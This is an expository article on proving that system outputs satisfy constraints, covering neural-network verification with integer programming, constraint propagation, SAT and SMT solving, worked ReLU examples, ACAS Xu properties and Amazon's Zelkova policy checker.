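# Constraint solving, integer programming and abstract interpretation for verifying that system outputs satisfy constraints

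## What it means to guarantee an output constraint

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as its designers intend. Researchers have traditionally applied it to programs and circuits, and since about 2010 they have also applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose numerical parameters are learned from data instead of written by hand. A basic goal is to prove that a system satisfies an output constraint, or property, which is a condition that the output must meet for every input in a stated set. For example, a collision-avoidance controller should never report a clear path while another aircraft is closing in head-on. Its maker would like to know that this holds for all such encounters, including those nobody simulated.

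Three communities built tools for proofs of this kind, originally for different purposes, and now work on the same problem. Integer programming came out of operations research (from 1958), constraint solving out of artificial intelligence (from 1962), and abstract interpretation out of the study of programming languages (from 1977).

Let f be the function that the system computes, X the set of permitted inputs and P the condition on the output. The task is to show that

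∀x ∈ X: P(f(x)),

that is, that P(f(x)) is true for every x in X. A verifier is a program that attempts this. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the older vocabulary of program proofs, in which membership of X is the precondition and P the postcondition, and gives about the smallest example possible. The precondition is x ≤ 0.1, the program adds 1 to x, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The property fails, because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. The value 0.1 is a counterexample: a permitted input whose output breaks the property.

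Choosing P is a separate problem, and harder than it looks. When Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct in 1949, he could check it against the mathematical definition of the factorial. Recognising a cat in a photograph has no such definition, so for most networks P can only be a partial property, meaning a condition that any acceptable network would meet. Albarghouthi, like some others in the field, thinks that finding the right properties is harder than proving them.

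### Networks, and two properties of them

A feedforward neural network computes f in layers. Each unit in a layer first computes an affine function of its inputs: it multiplies them by fixed weights, then adds the products and a constant. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum z, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). A ReLU is called active when z is positive and it outputs z unchanged, and inactive when z is negative and it outputs 0. ReLUs make f piecewise linear, meaning that X divides into regions and f follows a different affine formula in each. Without them, the layers would combine into a single affine map, and checking a linear property over a box of inputs would be routine.

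Two ReLUs are enough to show the difficulty, and the following function will serve as a running example. The inputs x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], and

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2),
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2),
y = h1 + h2.

The property is y ≤ 2.5.

Properties of real networks have the same form. The best-known ones concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network receives the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The third property covers an intruder approaching from directly ahead. Its input set X contains distances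 from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, intruder headings almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At those speeds the horizontal gap closes in under a second. The condition P is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The other example is local robustness, which Albarghouthi calls the most-studied property. Suppose a classifier, a network that gives a score to each possible label, correctly labels an image x0 as a handwritten seven. X is the set of all images in which each pixel differs from its value in x0 by at most a small amount ε, and P requires the score for "seven" to stay above every other score. Stating this property takes no knowledge of handwriting, whereas the aircraft property had to come from people who understand collision avoidance.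 Local robustness is also a weak property because it covers only images close to x0, and robustness around any other image needs a separate proof.

### Why testing does not settle the question

Running f on an input shows whether the constraint holds for that input, but the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] contains infinitely many inputs, as does the set of head-on encounters. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network whose inputs vary continuously. A grid with 100 values for each of the network's five inputs would have ten billion points and still leave gaps between them. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers allow 2^160 combinations, roughly 10^48, which is too many to enumerate.

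One might hope that a violation would at least be large enough to hit by chance. Networks offer no such assurance. Three ReLUs suffice to build

g(x) = [max(0, x − a + w) − 2·max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w)] / w,

which is 0 everywhere except on a narrow spike of height 1 around the point a. Let x range over [−1, 1], put a well inside that interval, set w to two millionths, and let the property be g(x) ≤ 0.5. The property fails on one millionth of the interval, and a million random tests have about a 37 percent chance of missing every failure.

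Verifiers therefore turn the question round. They look for an input that satisfies the negation of P:

∃x ∈ X: ¬P(f(x)).

If such an x exists, it is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds for all of X, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out. This formulation is logically equivalent to the original but much better suited to solvers for equations and inequalities, which are built to look for solutions and can take the negated property as one more inequality. In the running example, the solver looks for a point in the square where y > 2.5.

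Negating a property can change the structure of the problem. The aircraft property fails when "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four advisories, which is four inequalities that must hold together. Robustness among ten digits fails when any of the nine wrong labels scores at least as high as the right one, which amounts to nine separate searches, all of which must find nothing for the property to hold. Users of VNN-LIB, the query language that most verifiers read, had to negate the property by hand, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A query file describes the bad outcome, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

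### Verdicts, and what stands behind them

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Sat* (satisfiable) means it found a counterexample. *Unsat* (unsatisfiable) means no counterexample exists, so the property holds. *Unknown* means it reached neither conclusion, perhaps because it ran out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A program that answers unknown to every query is therefore sound, but it is not complete. A complete verifier always reaches sat or unsat, given enough time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which allowed just under two minutes for each ACAS Xu query. Even a complete verifier can run out of time under a limit of that kind.

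Verifiers can fall short of the ideal by being incomplete or unsound. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the common case of a method that is sound but incomplete. Such a method encloses all possible outputs in a set that may be too large, and when that set extends beyond the permitted region, the method cannot determine whether any real output does. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is unsound. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and answers unsat if the range of outputs it finds excludes a violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". This approach would very likely give the right answer on the running example but could easily give the wrong one on the spike function.

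Soundness is also relative to a mathematical description of the network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the query language in which whoever writes a query must explicitly permit this difference.

Of the two definite verdicts, sat is much easier for an outsider to check. It comes with an input, and anyone can confirm that the input lies in X, run the network on it once and look at the output. Suppose the property of the running example were y ≤ 1.9 and a verifier returned the point (1, 0). Then h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2, which violates the property regardless of how the verifier found the point. An unsat verdict is a claim about every point of X, and the only evidence for it is the verifier's reasoning, which may run to millions of steps. One can trust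 the verifier or have it produce a certificate, a record that a separate and simpler program can check.

The competition's rules reflect this. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the queries in advance, so when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the one reporting a violation to supply an input that causes it, and they run the network on that input to settle the dispute. This check catches false alarms automatically. A new tool called Agate had 955 results on the 2026 list of incorrect verdicts and missing counterexamples, and its developer said a late bug had made it output invalid counterexamples. A wrong unsat verdict is much harder to detect. Unless the organisers know the answer beforehand, they can detect it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and they still list mandatory proofs of unsat verdicts as a longer-term goal.

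### The running example, case by case

For two ReLUs, a complete proof fits in a small table. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which makes four cases. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles, one for each case. On each triangle, y is a linear expression.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Largest y | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
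| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | the whole triangle |

The true maximum is 2. No input gives y > 2.5, the correct verdict is unsat, and the property holds with 0.5 to spare.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases, and Katz and colleagues point out that a naive encoding can force a solver to go through all of them. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 10^90. The problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Many networks are easier than the worst case, however, because only unstable ReLUs, those whose argument can be negative or positive within X, multiply the cases. If the input set in the example is reduced to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, neither argument can fall below zero. Both ReLUs are then active for every input, and only the first row of the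 table remains.

A proof can also avoid going through the cases. Changing each input by at most d changes y by at most 2d, whichever ReLUs are active. At the origin y is 0, and every point of the square is within 1 of the origin in each input, so y ≤ 2 everywhere on the square. This argument replaces the four cases with one run of the function and a bound on its slope. The bound is a claim about all inputs, which we derived from the formula and could not have established with any number of test runs.

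The three traditions differ mainly in how they avoid enumerating every case. Integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, relaxes that requirement to get a linear bound on y, and splits into cases only where the bound is too weak to exclude a violation. Constraint solving treats the network and the negated property as one set of conditions and derives consequences from them. It picks a state for a ReLU only when it can derive nothing more, and continues until it reaches a counterexample or a contradiction. Abstract interpretation encloses X in a simple shape, passes that shape through the network one operation at a time, and checks whether the resulting shape lies entirely within the permitted outputs.

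## Integer programming: search guided by linear bounds, from 1958

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear expression, the objective, over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. By the 1950s planners could solve such programs with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region the inequalities describe, but the answers came out in fractions. In 1957 Ralph Gomory, a mathematician consulting for the US Navy, attended a presentation of a task-force model at which a speaker remarked that an answer of 1.3 aircraft carriers was not directly usable.

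Requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers turns a linear program into a mixed-integer linear program. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, their report on an open-source solver, write it as

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, and x_i a whole number for every i in a set I.

Changing the sign of c turns minimisation into maximisation. Dropping the whole-number condition leaves an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation. It keeps every solution of the original problem and adds fractional ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the original maximum. This makes integer programming useful for verification. If the relaxed maximum of y is at most 2.5, every output the network can produce is also at most 2.5.

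### Cutting and branching

When the relaxation's best point is fractional, one can add a cutting plane, or cut, which is an inequality that every integer solution satisfies but the current fractional optimum does not. Gomory (2010), introducing a reprint of his first paper on the subject, recalled that after a week of failed attempts he asked himself how he would begin on one particular problem. He would solve the linear program, and if the maximum was 7.14, the integer maximum could be no more than 7, because an objective with integer coefficients and integer variables takes only integer values. He could therefore add "objective ≤ 7" as a constraint without losing any integer solution. The same rounding works on other inequalities. If a and b are integers and 2a + 2b ≤ 3, then a + b ≤ 1.5, so a + b ≤ 1.

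Gomory found a way to derive cuts from the solved simplex table. He added them to the program, solved it again, and repeated this until the optimal solution had only integer values. He proved that the process always ends and published it as *Outline of an algorithm for integer solutions to linear programs* (1958). By 1960 he had extended it to programs in which only some variables must be integers, the kind that verification needs. The process could still take very long, though. One of his early computer runs, on a problem with at most about fifteen variables, produced reams of printout and no answer.

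Ailsa Land and Alison Doig took another route in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (1960). They had no computer and worked their examples on desk calculators. Their method, branch and bound, is still the core of integer-programming solvers. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, give its modern form, which for a maximisation problem runs as follows:

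1. Solve the linear relaxation.
2. If the relaxation has no solution, discard the problem, since it has none either. If every integer variable came out whole, the point is a real solution. Record it if it is the best so far.
3. If the relaxed maximum is no higher than the best solution already recorded, discard the problem, since nothing in it can do better.
4. Otherwise choose an integer variable with a fractional value t. Create one subproblem in which the variable is at most t rounded down, and another in which it is at least t rounded up. Every integer solution lies in one of the two, and the fractional point lies in neither. Go back to step 1 with each.

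The choice of variable in step 4 and the order in which the solver takes up subproblems affect only the running time. But as Hoen and Gleixner stress, wrongly discarding a subproblem can make the solver miss the true optimum.

Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, credits the idea to Land and Doig and two other groups, all working independently between 1957 and 1960, and traces the name to a 1963 paper on the travelling salesman problem. For decades branch and bound overshadowed cutting planes, which textbooks described as elegant but impractical. Cornuéjols (2012), in *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts*, found that hardly anyone had tested this opinion. In 1993 he persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to add Gomory's cuts to the relaxations inside a branch-and-bound search. The combination solved 86 percent of a standard problem collection,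 against 55 percent for branch and bound alone, and a referee who doubted the results asked for the code.

Commercial solvers adopted the cuts in 1999. In tests that Cornuéjols cites, a 2002 version of the solver CPLEX ran 54 times faster on average with cutting planes than without them, a larger gain than any other feature brought. A chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) attributes an almost tenfold speedup to the release that introduced cuts. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that new solver versions doubled in speed every 13 months over a 21-year period, on a benchmark of 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed. The total speedup over that period is a factor of several hundred thousand. Researchers who express a verification problem as an integer program benefit from these improvements without having to implement them.

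### A ReLU as four inequalities

A ReLU is not linear, but one variable d that must be 0 or 1 is enough to describe it with linear constraints. For h = max(0, z), with z between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ 2d,
h ≤ z + 2(1 − d).

If d = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, the second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth has no effect because z + 2 is never negative. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect because z never exceeds 2. So d indicates whether the ReLU is active.

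The 2s switch a constraint off. In general, "if d = 1 then a ≤ b" becomes a ≤ b + M(1 − d), where M is a constant large enough that a ≤ b + M always holds. This is called the big-M encoding, and it covers any "if" whose condition and consequences are linear, provided the quantities are bounded. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the maximum of several numbers similarly. Each number gets its own 0/1 variable, the variables must add up to 1, and the output may exceed a number only if that number's variable is 0. Only unstable ReLUs need a 0/1 variable, since the others reduce to h = z or h = 0.

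### Solving the running example

In the running example, both ReLU arguments, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, range over [−2, 2], so the four inequalities apply to each, with its own variable, d1 or d2. The objective is to maximise y = h1 + h2.

The relaxation lets d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, the last two inequalities then allow h to be as large as 1 + z/2, at d = (z + 2)/4. The relaxed maximum of y is 3, attained for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with d1 = d2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The real network outputs 2 for that input, so the point is not a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but the bound of 3 is too loose to prove that property.

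How can anyone be sure that the relaxation allows nothing above 3? The solver could simply have missed a better point. The proof is an addition. Take the upper limits on h1 and h2:

h1 ≤ 2·d1,
h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2 − 2·d1,
h2 ≤ 2·d2,
h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2 − 2·d2.

The four inequalities add up to 2y ≤ 2·x1 + 4. Halving gives y ≤ x1 + 2, and since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 3.

Arguments of this form work for every linear program. One multiplies each constraint by a nonnegative weight, here ½ for each of the four and 1 for x1 ≤ 1, so that the sum has the objective on its left side. The right side is then an upper bound on the objective. Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is also a linear program, called the dual. The duality theorem states that if the original program has an optimum, the dual has the same one. As Cook notes, any admissible weights give a valid bound, even if it is not the best.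 In solvers, a bound from a relaxation is therefore called a dual bound, and anyone with the weights can check it by multiplying and adding. If a subproblem has no solutions, suitable weights combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. These weights are called a Farkas certificate and are used to build checkable proofs.

Since 3 is too high, the solver branches, here on d1.

| Fixed so far | Relaxed maximum of y | Reached at (x1, x2) | Next step |
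|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | (1, 0) | branch on d1 |
| d1 = 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | d2 comes out as 1, so this is a real solution |
| d1 = 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | d2 comes out as 0.5, so branch on d2 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | discard |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | discard |

The maximum is 2, so the property holds. The solver needed five linear programs, more than the four cases in the earlier table. But in the row d1 = 0, a single bound ruled out two cases. In a larger network, a subproblem with k undecided ReLUs covers up to 2^k cases, and one low enough bound rules them all out.

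Two cuts would have made the branching unnecessary. Because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 for every permitted input. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding the two gives y ≤ 2. The big-M relaxation does not imply these inequalities because it uses only the sum z, not the individual inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a ReLU adds up n inputs from [−1, 1], with n even, and the inputs alternate between 1 and −1. The real output is 0, but the relaxation allows n/2. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives the general family to which the two cuts belong. This family grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a solver adds only the cuts that the current fractional point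 violates. Specialised verifiers later incorporated cuts made for networks.

### The price of loose constants

Any constant M ≥ 2 would also describe the two ReLUs correctly, but the relaxed maximum would be 1 + M. With M = 10 it is 11 instead of 3, and fixing d1 = 0 lowers it only to 6. The solver then has to examine all four cases and solve seven linear programs. A constant below 2 would exclude permitted inputs such as (1, 1), where h1 = 2, so the resulting proof would not cover them.

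Loose bounds can make verification much slower. Tjeng and colleagues checked a digit classifier with about 4,800 ReLUs, first with separate lower and upper bounds for each ReLU's argument, then with one symmetric constant, the larger of the two in absolute value. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600, and the average number of subproblems from 2 to almost 1,300. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, since each layer's bounds depend on the encoding of the layers before it. Tight bounds also take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with rough ones from interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through each operation. They solve linear programs to refine a bound only where the result could still improve the encoding.

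### What an objective adds

A search for a point with y > 2.5 gives a yes or no. Maximising y gives the worst output, 2, and an input that causes it, which answers the question for every threshold. For a classifier, Huchette and colleagues maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. Any permitted input that makes this difference positive is a counterexample, and a negative upper bound on the difference proves that none exists for that label. The objective can also be a distance, as when Tjeng and colleagues compute how far an image must change before the network misclassifies it. For y to reach 1.5 in the running example, at least one input must move 0.75 from the origin, and the point (0.75, 0) is sufficient.

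Having an objective also makes a search useful before it finishes. At any moment the solver has a primal bound, which is a value that some real input attains, and a dual bound, which no input can exceed. The difference between them is called the gap. In the running example, solving the first relaxation and running the network once at (1, 0) shows that the maximum lies between 2 and 3. If an output of 3 is acceptable, the search can stop there. Methods that only look for bad inputs can raise the primal bound, but a guarantee needs the dual bound, which is why Anderson and colleagues recommend integer programming for verification.

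### Linear constraints and rounded numbers

The encoding requires the input set to be a union of regions bounded by linear inequalities, the property to combine linear conditions, and each layer to be piecewise linear, as ReLUs, convolutions and maxima are. The softmax function, which many classifiers use at the end to turn scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, but it preserves the order of the scores, so a check of which label scores highest can leave it out. Smooth nonlinear functions inside the network, such as the logistic function, have no exact encoding of this kind. Some solvers, including SCIP, accept nonlinear constraints directly but must then relax those as well.

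A less visible limit is that nearly all solvers compute with rounded numbers and allow small violations. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, by default accepts a constraint violated by up to 0.000001 and treats a variable as whole if it is within 0.00001 of an integer, according to *Tolerances and User-Scaling* in its manual. The manual gives the example of a big-M constraint x ≤ 1,000,000·y, where y is meant to be 0 or 1. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as 0, which allows x to be 9.999. In a network encoded with a constant that large, an "inactive" ReLU could output almost 10. With a constant of 2, the same tolerance allows at most 0.00002.

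Such slack adds false solutions, which can raise the bound and cause false alarms, but running the network exposes those. Rounding in the other direction is more dangerous, because a dual bound that is slightly too low can make the solver discard a subproblem that contains a violation. Cuts carry a similar risk. Cornuéjols reports that practitioners know cuts occasionally remove the true optimum. Solvers also stop by default when the gap between the dual bound and the best solution found is small (0.0001 to 0.01 percent in commercial products), so a verifier has to compare its threshold with the dual bound and not with that solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that the company cannot supply a mathematical proof that a returned integer solution is optimal.

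Hoen and Gleixner measured how often such errors occur by rechecking in exact arithmetic which subproblems a simplified version of SCIP had discarded. They used 57 easy problems and 50 chosen for numerical difficulty. The vast majority of decisions were correct, and where errors occurred, they typically affected fewer than ten subproblems. This is more reassuring for planning shipments than for verification, where a single wrongly discarded subproblem may hold the only counterexample.

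Hoen and Gleixner describe a repair based on duality, which corrects the solver's approximate weights in exact arithmetic until they are admissible and accepts the slightly weaker bound that results. SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, was the first version to offer users a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs without tolerances. Hojny and colleagues also added the ability to write a certificate of its reasoning.

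## Constraint solving: search guided by logical inference, from 1962

Constraint solving discards a group of cases when a chain of deductions ends in a contradiction, whereas branch and bound discards a group when a linear bound shows that it cannot contain a violation. Constraint solving needs no objective or linear program, and it can handle any kind of constraint from which the solver can draw consequences.

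Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, brought earlier work on the subject into one framework. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that permit some combinations of values and forbid the rest. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. University of Glasgow's *Arc consistency (ac)*, a set of lecture slides, has a small example with four variables, each between 1 and 5:

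V1 < V2,
V1 < V4,
V2 + V3 > 6,
V2 + V4 = 5.

### Backtracking and propagation

The obvious method is backtracking. The solver gives the variables values one at a time and tests each constraint as soon as all its variables have values. When a constraint fails, the solver returns to the most recent variable that still has untried values. A single failure can rule out many combinations, but backtracking tends to repeat the same failure. One of Mackworth's examples includes three variables that can only be a or b and must be in strictly increasing alphabetical order, which is impossible with two letters. A search that started with two other variables failed on these three four times, once for each pair of earlier values that had not already been ruled out.

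Mackworth's remedy was to delete hopeless values before the search starts. A constraint between V and W is arc consistent in the direction from V to W if every value left in V's domain has a partner in W's domain that satisfies the constraint. A value without a partner cannot be part of any solution. Deleting it may leave values of other variables without partners, so the AC-3 algorithm keeps a list of what it still has to check:

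1. List every constraint between two variables, once in each direction.
2. Take an entry (V, W) off the list and delete every value of V that has no partner in W's domain.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, put back every entry (U, V) in which U is a variable other than W, because values of U may have lost their partners.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The idea came from a procedure David Waltz had developed for computer vision. AC-3's worst-case running time grows with the number of constraints times the cube of the largest domain size, whereas backtracking time tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

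In the Glasgow example, V1 < V2 removes 5 from V1 and 1 from V2, and V1 < V4 removes 1 from V4. V2 and V4 are now both at least 2 and add up to 5, so each is 2 or 3. V3 must then be 4 or 5, and V1 must be 1 or 2. The solver has cut 625 combinations to 16 without guessing.

No solution has V1 = 2, however, because V2 and V4 would then both be 3 and add up to 6. AC-3 does not detect this because each constraint on its own allows V1 to be 2. Shrinking domains one constraint at a time is called propagation. *Background*, part of the documentation for the constraint-programming system ECLiPSe, points out that propagation does not remove the need for search. Solvers alternate between the two, guessing a value, propagating its consequences, and undoing the guess if a domain becomes empty. Guessing V1 = 2 leaves only 3 for V2 and for V4, and the sum constraint then empties a domain, so V1 must be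 1.

### Boolean search that learns from its failures

The smallest useful domain has two values, true and false. *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) described a search procedure for this case. It is now known as DPLL, after the three of them and Hilary Putnam, who worked with Davis on an earlier version. Its input is a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Applying this rule repeatedly is called unit propagation. When the rule gives no new values, the procedure picks a variable and tries both values. The clauses have no solution exactly when both attempts fail.

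The earlier version eliminated a variable by combining the clauses that contained it with those that contained its negation, instead of splitting into cases. The two rules are equivalent in theory, but elimination made formulas grow too fast for the memory of an IBM 704, which held 32,768 words. With splitting, the program could work on one case and store the other on tape. It took less than two minutes to prove a formula that an earlier program had failed to prove in 21 minutes. But it could not prove that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse, because the proof required at least 3,003 substitutions into the axioms and the program had room for about 1,300. For some formulas, success depended on the order of the punched cards.

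DPLL keeps no record of why a case failed. Marques-Silva and Sakallah, in *GRASP* (1999), took each conflict as a sign that the formula lacked a clause that would have prevented it. Their program works out such a clause and adds it. The following example comes from Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, with the variables renamed:

1. p ∨ w ∨ ¬q
2. p ∨ ¬r
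3. q ∨ r ∨ s
4. ¬s ∨ ¬t
5. v ∨ ¬s ∨ ¬u
6. t ∨ u

Suppose the solver has made five guesses. The second set v to false, the third set w to false, and the fifth set p to false. The first and fourth set variables that do not occur in these clauses. After the fifth guess, unit propagation runs as follows.

| Clause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | q is false |
| 2 | r is false |
| 3 | s is true |
| 4 | t is false |
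| 5 | u is false |
| 6 | conflict: t and u are both false |

To find the cause, the solver works backwards from clause 6, t ∨ u. Clause 4 made t false because s was true, so the solver replaces t with ¬s and gets ¬s ∨ u. Clause 5 made u false because s was true and v was false, so u becomes ¬s ∨ v. The result is the learned clause

¬s ∨ v.

It follows from clauses 4, 5 and 6 alone, so it holds whatever the guesses were. The solver can now jump back to the second guess, drop the three guesses after it, and immediately set s to false. Plain backtracking would have changed p first and could have run into the same conflict again under other values of p and w.

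Each replacement is a valid logical step called resolution, so a learned clause never removes a solution, and the search remains sound and complete. Learned clauses take up memory, so solvers regularly delete some of them. GRASP outperformed its competitors on most but not all benchmarks. Marques-Silva and colleagues list hardware and software checking among the many later uses of clause learning.

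### Calling a solver for arithmetic

Networks compute with numbers, which a Boolean solver does not understand. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) closes this gap by pairing a Boolean solver with a solver for a particular theory, such as linear arithmetic. A small example, adapted from Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how the two work together. The formula is

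x ≤ y, and y ≤ 0, and (y > 0 or x > 0).

The SMT solver replaces x ≤ y with a Boolean variable A, y > 0 with B and x > 0 with C. The formula becomes A ∧ ¬B ∧ (B ∨ C), and the Boolean solver satisfies it by making A and C true and B false. The arithmetic solver then tests whether x ≤ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 can all hold. The first two inequalities add up to x ≤ 0, which contradicts the third. This sum is a Farkas certificate, as used in integer programming, and it identifies which inequalities contradict each other. The arithmetic solver returns the conflict to the Boolean solver as a new clause, ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬C. No Boolean assignment satisfies the enlarged formula, so the SMT solver reports unsat. If the first condition were x ≥ y, the arithmetic solver would find a solution such as x = 1, y = 0.

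A ReLU fits this language directly:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

Unlike the big-M encoding, this formula needs no constant that bounds z. Properties can also combine "and", "or" and "if" freely. When checking the robustness of a digit classifier, a single formula joins the nine ways of failing, one for each wrong label, with "or". A clause learned while examining one wrong label can then shorten the search on the others.

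### Backward reasoning on the running example

Propagation extends to real numbers if the solver stores only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Every constraint then gives rules for tightening these limits. For example, y = h1 + h2 implies that h1 is at least the lower limit of y minus the upper limit of h2. If h = max(0, z) and the lower limit of h is positive, the ReLU is active and h = z. Because computers round real numbers, the solver must round lower limits down and upper limits up to stay sound.

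In the running example, the solver looks for a violation of y ≤ 2.5. It can assume y ≥ 2.5, which is slightly weaker than the negated property y > 2.5, because ruling out the weaker condition also rules out the stronger one.

| What the solver uses | What follows |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1] | h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2] |
| y ≥ 2.5, and neither h exceeds 2 | h1 and h2 are at least 0.5 |
| both outputs are positive | h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 |
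| x1 ≤ 1 | x2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5] |
| the new limits on x2 | h1 and h2 are at most 1.5 |
| y ≥ 2.5 again | h1 and h2 are at least 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 again | x2 = 0 |
| x2 = 0 | h1 and h2 are at most 1, so y ≤ 2: contradiction |

The verdict is unsat, with no case split. The integer program needed five linear programs for the same result.

This gain comes from reasoning backwards from the negated property. Forward propagation alone, from the inputs to the output, shows only that y lies between 0 and 4, which is a looser upper bound than the 3 from the linear relaxation. Once the solver assumes y ≥ 2.5, it can exclude every part of the square where either ReLU is inactive. An integer-programming solver given y ≥ 2.5 as an extra constraint could make the same deductions and set both of its 0/1 variables to 1 before branching.

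### Where long arithmetic defeats propagation

Propagation can take much longer than it does in this example. If the property were y ≤ 2.001, the same deductions would still lead to a contradiction, but each round would tighten the limits by only 0.001, so the proof would take about a thousand rounds. For y ≤ 2, which is also true, the limits would stop improving and propagation would never prove it. Once both ReLUs are known to be active, a linear solver can add h1 = x1 + x2 to h2 = x1 − x2 and get y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 in one step. Propagation cannot do this because it never combines two constraints.

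Backward reasoning also weakens as sums get longer. Suppose y is the sum of 100 ReLU outputs, each between 0 and 2. The other 99 can contribute up to 198, so y must be above 198, out of a possible 200, before the solver can infer that a given ReLU is active. Units in real networks often add up hundreds of inputs, and the solver then has to guess. Each guess can end in an arithmetic conflict involving many inequalities, and a clause learned from such a conflict excludes few other cases. According to Leofante and colleagues, the early attempts to verify networks with SMT solvers handled only tens of activation functions. Katz and colleagues later designed Reluplex for the aircraft networks, building the ReLU into the arithmetic solver.

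### Checking access policies at Amazon

SMT solving suits systems with complicated logic and little arithmetic, such as the software that controls who may read or change data stored with Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider. Customers write policies made up of "allow" and "deny" statements. Each request specifies who is asking, what they want to do, and which file or other resource the action applies to. The system grants the request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

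Amazon's tool Zelkova checks such policies against all possible requests. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains that the tool's basic operation is to prove that one policy is no more permissive than another. Zelkova looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second does not, and if none exists, the claim holds. A user can therefore express a property as a policy that allows the most access they would accept.

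In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because Y lets anyone on the internet who is not a student read the answers.

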